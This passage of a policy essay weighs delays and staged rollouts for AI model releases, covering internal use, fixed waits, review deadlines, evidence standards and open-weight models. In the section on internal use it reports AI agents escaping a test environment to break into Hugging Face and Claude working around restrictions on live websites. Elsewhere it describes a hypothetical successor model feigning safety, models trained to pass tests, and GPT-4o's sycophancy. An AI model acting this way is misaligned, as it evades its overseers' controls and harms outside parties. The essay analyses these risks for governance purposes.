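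More rivals make the race worse, and a standard or agreement may not cover all of them. The European Union has struggled to turn its AI rules into precise technical standards, and a developer can release first in a country without such rules. If the leading American developers agreed to hold every new model for six months, while Moonshot stayed three months behind them and kept publishing its weights, Moonshot's open-weight models would be better than anything the American companies sold to the public.

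### Using a model without releasing it

A developer that delays a release can still use the model internally. Anthropic's staff started using the first version of Mythos on February 24, 2026, according to the AI Futures post, six weeks before the company announced Mythos Preview.

Internal use can harm outsiders too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report on AI hacking by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes how the AI found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and carried out the break-in on its own. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for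 its internal evaluations.

Delaying public release would not have prevented either problem, because both arose inside the companies. If developers respond to a delay by running more tests, they could cause more such accidents unless they also get better at containing the models.

The AI Futures post uses the same fact to argue against delaying public access. Its author worries most about AI systems that can do AI research, because a company could privately use one to build a much more capable successor. If the first system had bad goals or served only a few people, it could pass on those goals or loyalties. By the time anyone considered releasing the successor, it might be too late to intervene, because the successor might pretend to be safe or its developer might be unwilling to give up something so useful.

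During a delay, the public and most of the government would be judging AI by older models. Suppose a company finishes a better model every two months and releases each one four months late. It stays two models ahead of what everyone else can see. If AI speeds up the company's research and it finishes a model every month, the same delay puts it four models ahead. The company's leaders would have abilities that nobody else had, and outside researchers could not study the systems that mattered most.

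The author therefore advises against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. If a model can nearly automate AI research, the author even suggests releasing it to the public before the developer uses it for that research. A restricted release would miss most of the benefit because it would do little to make the public aware of what AI can do.

This argument is weaker when the main danger is misuse. The author accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse over the following weeks or months, but is unsure about its effect over the next few years and expects the delay to be harmful in the long run. If society goes a long time without seeing better models, the eventual jump will be larger and people will be less prepared. But a short delay can be useful even if defenders do nothing with the time. If a model would enable one serious attack a month, keeping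 it from attackers for three months prevents three attacks.

The balance also differs between hacking and biology. Defenders can patch software, but a vaccine against a new disease is likely to take longer than the few months before an open-weight model catches up. However, the AI Futures post points out that a developer can block dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders much. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers make many of the same requests.

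A developer that runs a model on its own servers can therefore avoid some of the conflict between the two arguments. It can release the model for general use while blocking the most dangerous subjects, as Anthropic tried with Fable 5. The public then sees most of what the model can do, but the developer keeps the unrestricted version for itself and its partners.

An open-weight developer does not have that option, because users can remove the blocks, though they may not need to. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The case for delaying a release because of misuse is therefore strongest for open-weight models.

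The weaknesses in internet cryptography show how hard it can be to satisfy both arguments. Publishing the methods would have helped attackers, but keeping the discoveries secret meant that for a time two AI companies and the US government knew about weaknesses in encryption that other people still relied on.

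## How should a delay be set, and how should it end?

A delay can end on a fixed date, when a reviewer decides, when the developer produces the evidence agreed in advance, or in steps as more people use the product. The choice matters most when time runs out and nobody is sure whether the product is safe.

| Design | Who has to prove something | What happens if time runs out | How people can game it | Staff it needs |
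|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait | Nobody | The product goes ahead | Start the clock early, or split a big change into small ones | A few people to check compliance |
| Deadline for the reviewer | The reviewer if silence means approval, the developer if it means refusal | Approval, refusal or a penalty for the reviewer, depending on the law | Developers send bad news late, and reviewers ask for more at the last minute | Enough reviewers for the busiest months |
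| Wait for stated evidence | The developer | The wait continues | Train the model to pass the test, or weaken the standard | Experts who can design tests and recognise cheating |
| Stages with growing exposure | The developer, before each step | Access stays at its current level | Pick easy first users, or avoid looking for harm | Investigators throughout the release |

### A fixed wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks for a legal speed limit on AI development and rejects a general pause. A developer that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports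 that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself and may lengthen that later.

The wait would slow research by less than its full length, because staff could keep using the previous model. Suppose research goes 1.5 times as fast with the new model. During a 90-day wait, staff would do work that would take 60 days with the new model, so they would lose 30 days. With a 14-day wait, they would lose about five days.

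The rule would have more effect if AI took over the research. Even if each model could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait.

A fixed wait doesn't require anyone to test the model, and the developer can go ahead at the end whatever any tests find. Amodei therefore wants other rules alongside it, including mandatory outside testing and government power to block a model's release, training or internal use (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Testers would need enough time. Anthropic's 14 days contain 10 working days, half of the 20 in the European code of practice. Sixty days contain about 43 working days.

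Amodei's wait applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could avoid it with a series of small updates. A law could prevent this by comparing each model with the best one the developer was using 90 days earlier. Small updates would then add up and eventually trigger the wait.

### A deadline for the reviewer

When Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, the drug would have been approved automatically if the FDA had not responded within 60 days. Today a drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its deadline, and the agency risks losing fees. But when an exchange applies to list a new product, the proposal is still approved automatically if the SEC misses its deadline.

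For AI, the default when a review runs late could depend on whether the developer can undo the release. The developer could open a model on its own servers to a small group in the meantime, but an open-weight model would have to wait for the decision.

A deadline can also lower the quality of the review, as the FDA's record suggests, and both sides can exploit it. A developer can submit unfavorable results in the final week, and a reviewer who has run out of time can ask for another study, whether or not it would be useful.

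The closest current example in AI is the voluntary American framework, which gives the government up to 30 days of early access. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow "a well-defined administrative process", which would improve on the present secrecy.

A gatekeeper has to have enough reviewers to keep up with new releases. The Centre for the Governance of AI counted 375 language model releases by four developers in eight years, or about 47 a year. If a team spent four weeks on each release, the gatekeeper would need four teams. With six people per team, as in the METR team at Anthropic, that is 24 evaluators, plus some spare capacity for busy months. Many of those releases were probably too weak to need a full review, so a quick first check could save a lot of work.

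### Waiting for evidence

Helen Toner thinks developers should take "enough time" to meet a safety standard, which puts the burden of proof on them. The delay ends only when they meet the standard, so developers gain nothing by just waiting. But somebody has to decide what evidence is enough. Axios quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as saying the length of such pauses will depend on market pressures and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment.

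Anthropic is now using this kind of delay on its own judgement, postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It says it will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't ready. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work and that the company has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is evidence that people used the time, but we can't tell from the number of fixes how many serious flaws remain.

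A clearer rule would state the test in advance. For example, a developer might have to show that its monitoring system catches AI agents that try to hide what they are doing. If testers staged 300 such attempts and the system caught them all, then by the rule of three they could be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. That estimate applies only to attempts like the ones in the test, so testers would have to keep inventing new ones without revealing them to the developer.

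*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a stricter system for the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, and monitoring would continue afterwards. The earlier approval could prevent dangers that arise during internal use, but there would be no model to test yet. The developer could offer only indirect evidence, such as results from smaller models, a forecast of the new model's capabilities, and a plan for securing it.

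The proposal lists five difficulties: specifying what a model must show before deployment, designing experiments that reliably show it, dealing with developers who deploy without permission, filtering out safe models early, and managing the burden of the process. If nobody can solve the first two, the wait could last indefinitely, or officials could give in and accept weak evidence.

### OpenAI's yardstick

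On November 30, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, presents these limits as a way to keep building smarter AI without people losing control.

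OpenAI says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company does not say where that limit is, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), an online-learning researcher, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That description is fair so far, though developers could still add numbers and penalties.

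OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, called pretraining. Lower scores are better. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For example, if it assigns two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each had been one of four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

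*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the measure has remained useful while many other tests have become obsolete. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks it is much better than measuring computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but doubted that loss could support a limit by itself, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterward. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3,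 so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also thinks developers could adjust their training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. If the limit applied only to pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks at this stage contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also pointed out that developers held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods, which might make the next model a bigger jump.

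Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. That would solve the problem with GPT-4.5 and o3, but any limit on capability gives a developer an incentive to make its model look weak. A gatekeeper could reduce this incentive by using the highest credible score, including those the developer advertises to customers.

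Even with a perfect measure of capability, a developer would know only when to stop, and would need separate evidence about safeguards to decide when to continue.

### Would these rules protect the leading companies?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects that Amodei's company is winning the race and should not be the one to set the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges earlier accusations of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

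Delay can favour established companies even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a start-up spends $10 million a month and has only one product. A three-month wait before release costs it $30 million while it earns nothing. A large developer can keep selling its previous model, and it already has staff who know how to deal with regulators.

The usual reply is to apply the rules only to the most capable models. *Certified Safe* covers only the largest projects, and Amodei's wait would not affect a start-up well behind the frontier. A delay that applies only to the leaders also gives everyone else time to catch up. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week postponement "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

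This reply works until a smaller company reaches the frontier and has to pass the same test as the leaders, perhaps with less money and no older product to sell. Governments could help by paying for its first evaluation, as the FDA does when it waives the fee for a small company's first drug application. They could also stop the leading developers from writing the tests. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, since a single company that doesn't go along with the others could endanger the public.

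People who want America to stay ahead also worry that China could catch up during a delay. Amodei would combine the speed limit with tighter controls on chip exports, a ban on China's remote use of data centres, and stronger action against theft and distillation. If those measures failed, a long delay could let developers who aren't bound by the rules take the lead.

### Updating a few machines first

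Many software companies release updates in stages. They send a new version to a small group of machines, compare its crash rate with the old version's, and continue if the results look normal.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers all over the world at once. The file made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st piece of data when there were only 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

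CrowdStrike already let customers stay a version or two behind on its main program, but it sent files like this one, which help the program recognise new attacks, to everyone immediately. It had a good reason to hurry, since customers are exposed to a new attack until the file arrives. But the fault appeared as soon as a computer loaded the file, so sending it to 1,000 machines first would have revealed the problem within minutes. An hour's delay for the others would have prevented almost all of the damage.

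CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but many that had crashed could not download the correction, and people had to repair them by hand. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files as well.

The outage is almost an ideal case for staging, because a computer crash is obvious. GPT-4o's sycophancy was harder to catch, since the users in the first stage seemed to like it.

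### From 1,000 users to 3 million

Suppose a developer expects a new AI service to eventually have 100 million users. The developer could admit 1,000 users, then 30,000, then 3 million, before opening the service to everyone. The limits in the table come from the rule of three, but the stage lengths and stopping rules are only examples.

| Users | If none suffers a given harm, its rate is probably below | Length | What stops the expansion |
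|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 4 weeks | One serious injury that the service probably caused |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 weeks | Three similar serious cases, or one near miss that could have hurt many people |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 12 weeks | More serious cases than among similar people without access, or a failure of the safeguards |

Each stage has to be long enough for harm to appear and for someone to report it. The first could last four weeks, with two weeks for people to use the service and then two for investigators to follow up. Later stages are longer because bad advice about a long illness, or dependence on the service, may take months to cause visible harm.

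Suppose the service seriously harms 1 user in 1,000. The first stage has a 63% chance of including at least one case. If it doesn't, the second stage will include about 30, which should be enough for the developer to notice. That is far fewer than the 3,000 cases expected if the developer had admitted 3 million people at once.

The developer has to record how many people use the service and how much they use it. It should also log the model version, the safeguards in place, complaints, and any actions an AI agent takes outside the conversation. It should contact people who stop using the service, since some may have left because it hurt them. The developer has to keep these records for longer than the stages last. Anthropic's 30-day retention period for Fable 5 logs would be too short to investigate a harm that appears in the third month.

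To tell whether the service makes a common problem more frequent, the developer needs a comparison group. It could choose users by lottery from a waiting list and compare them with the people still waiting. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people would have a mental health crisis during a stage anyway, and the service raises that rate by half. With 30,000 people in each group, the expected counts are 45 among users and 30 among those waiting, a difference that could be due to chance. With 3 million in each group, the expected counts are 4,500 and 3,000, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer would have to follow the people on the waiting list as carefully as the users, and some of those waiting might be using another chatbot.

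If a case stops the expansion, the developer should investigate before admitting anyone else, and switch the service off for existing users if the danger is immediate. If the developer changes the model, it has to repeat the tests and start a new count for any behaviour the change could affect, because the earlier users tried the old model.

Even the largest stage could miss a harm that is rarer than 1 in a million, takes years to develop, or affects people who don't use the service, such as the victims of fake videos. The earlier stages could also miss criminal misuse. If 1 user in 100,000 wants to use the model for a serious crime, the expected number of such users is 0.01 in the first stage, 0.3 in the second and 30 in the third. A first stage with no reported problems is therefore almost no evidence about misuse, so experts have to test the safeguards deliberately.

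The whole schedule takes 24 weeks, almost twice the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models. If a developer used the schedule for every model, an open-weight rival might often catch up before it ended. Skipping stages for small changes could save time, but CrowdStrike's outage and GPT-4o's sycophancy both came from updates that seemed routine.

### Why this does not work for weights

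A developer could first send a model's weights to 1,000 approved people, but any of them could publish the file. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none would is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

If a problem appeared later, the developer could stop sending out copies or publish a corrected version, but people who wanted the dangerous version could still use and share it. The developer would not know how many people had it, and so could not calculate a rate of harm.

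An open-weight developer can still run the stages on its own servers and publish the weights afterwards. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before the weights were due, which is too short for even the first stage in the table. The developer also has to test the model without its safeguards, because people who download it can remove them. If that version is too dangerous to give to the public, three successful stages with the safeguards on don't justify publishing the weights.
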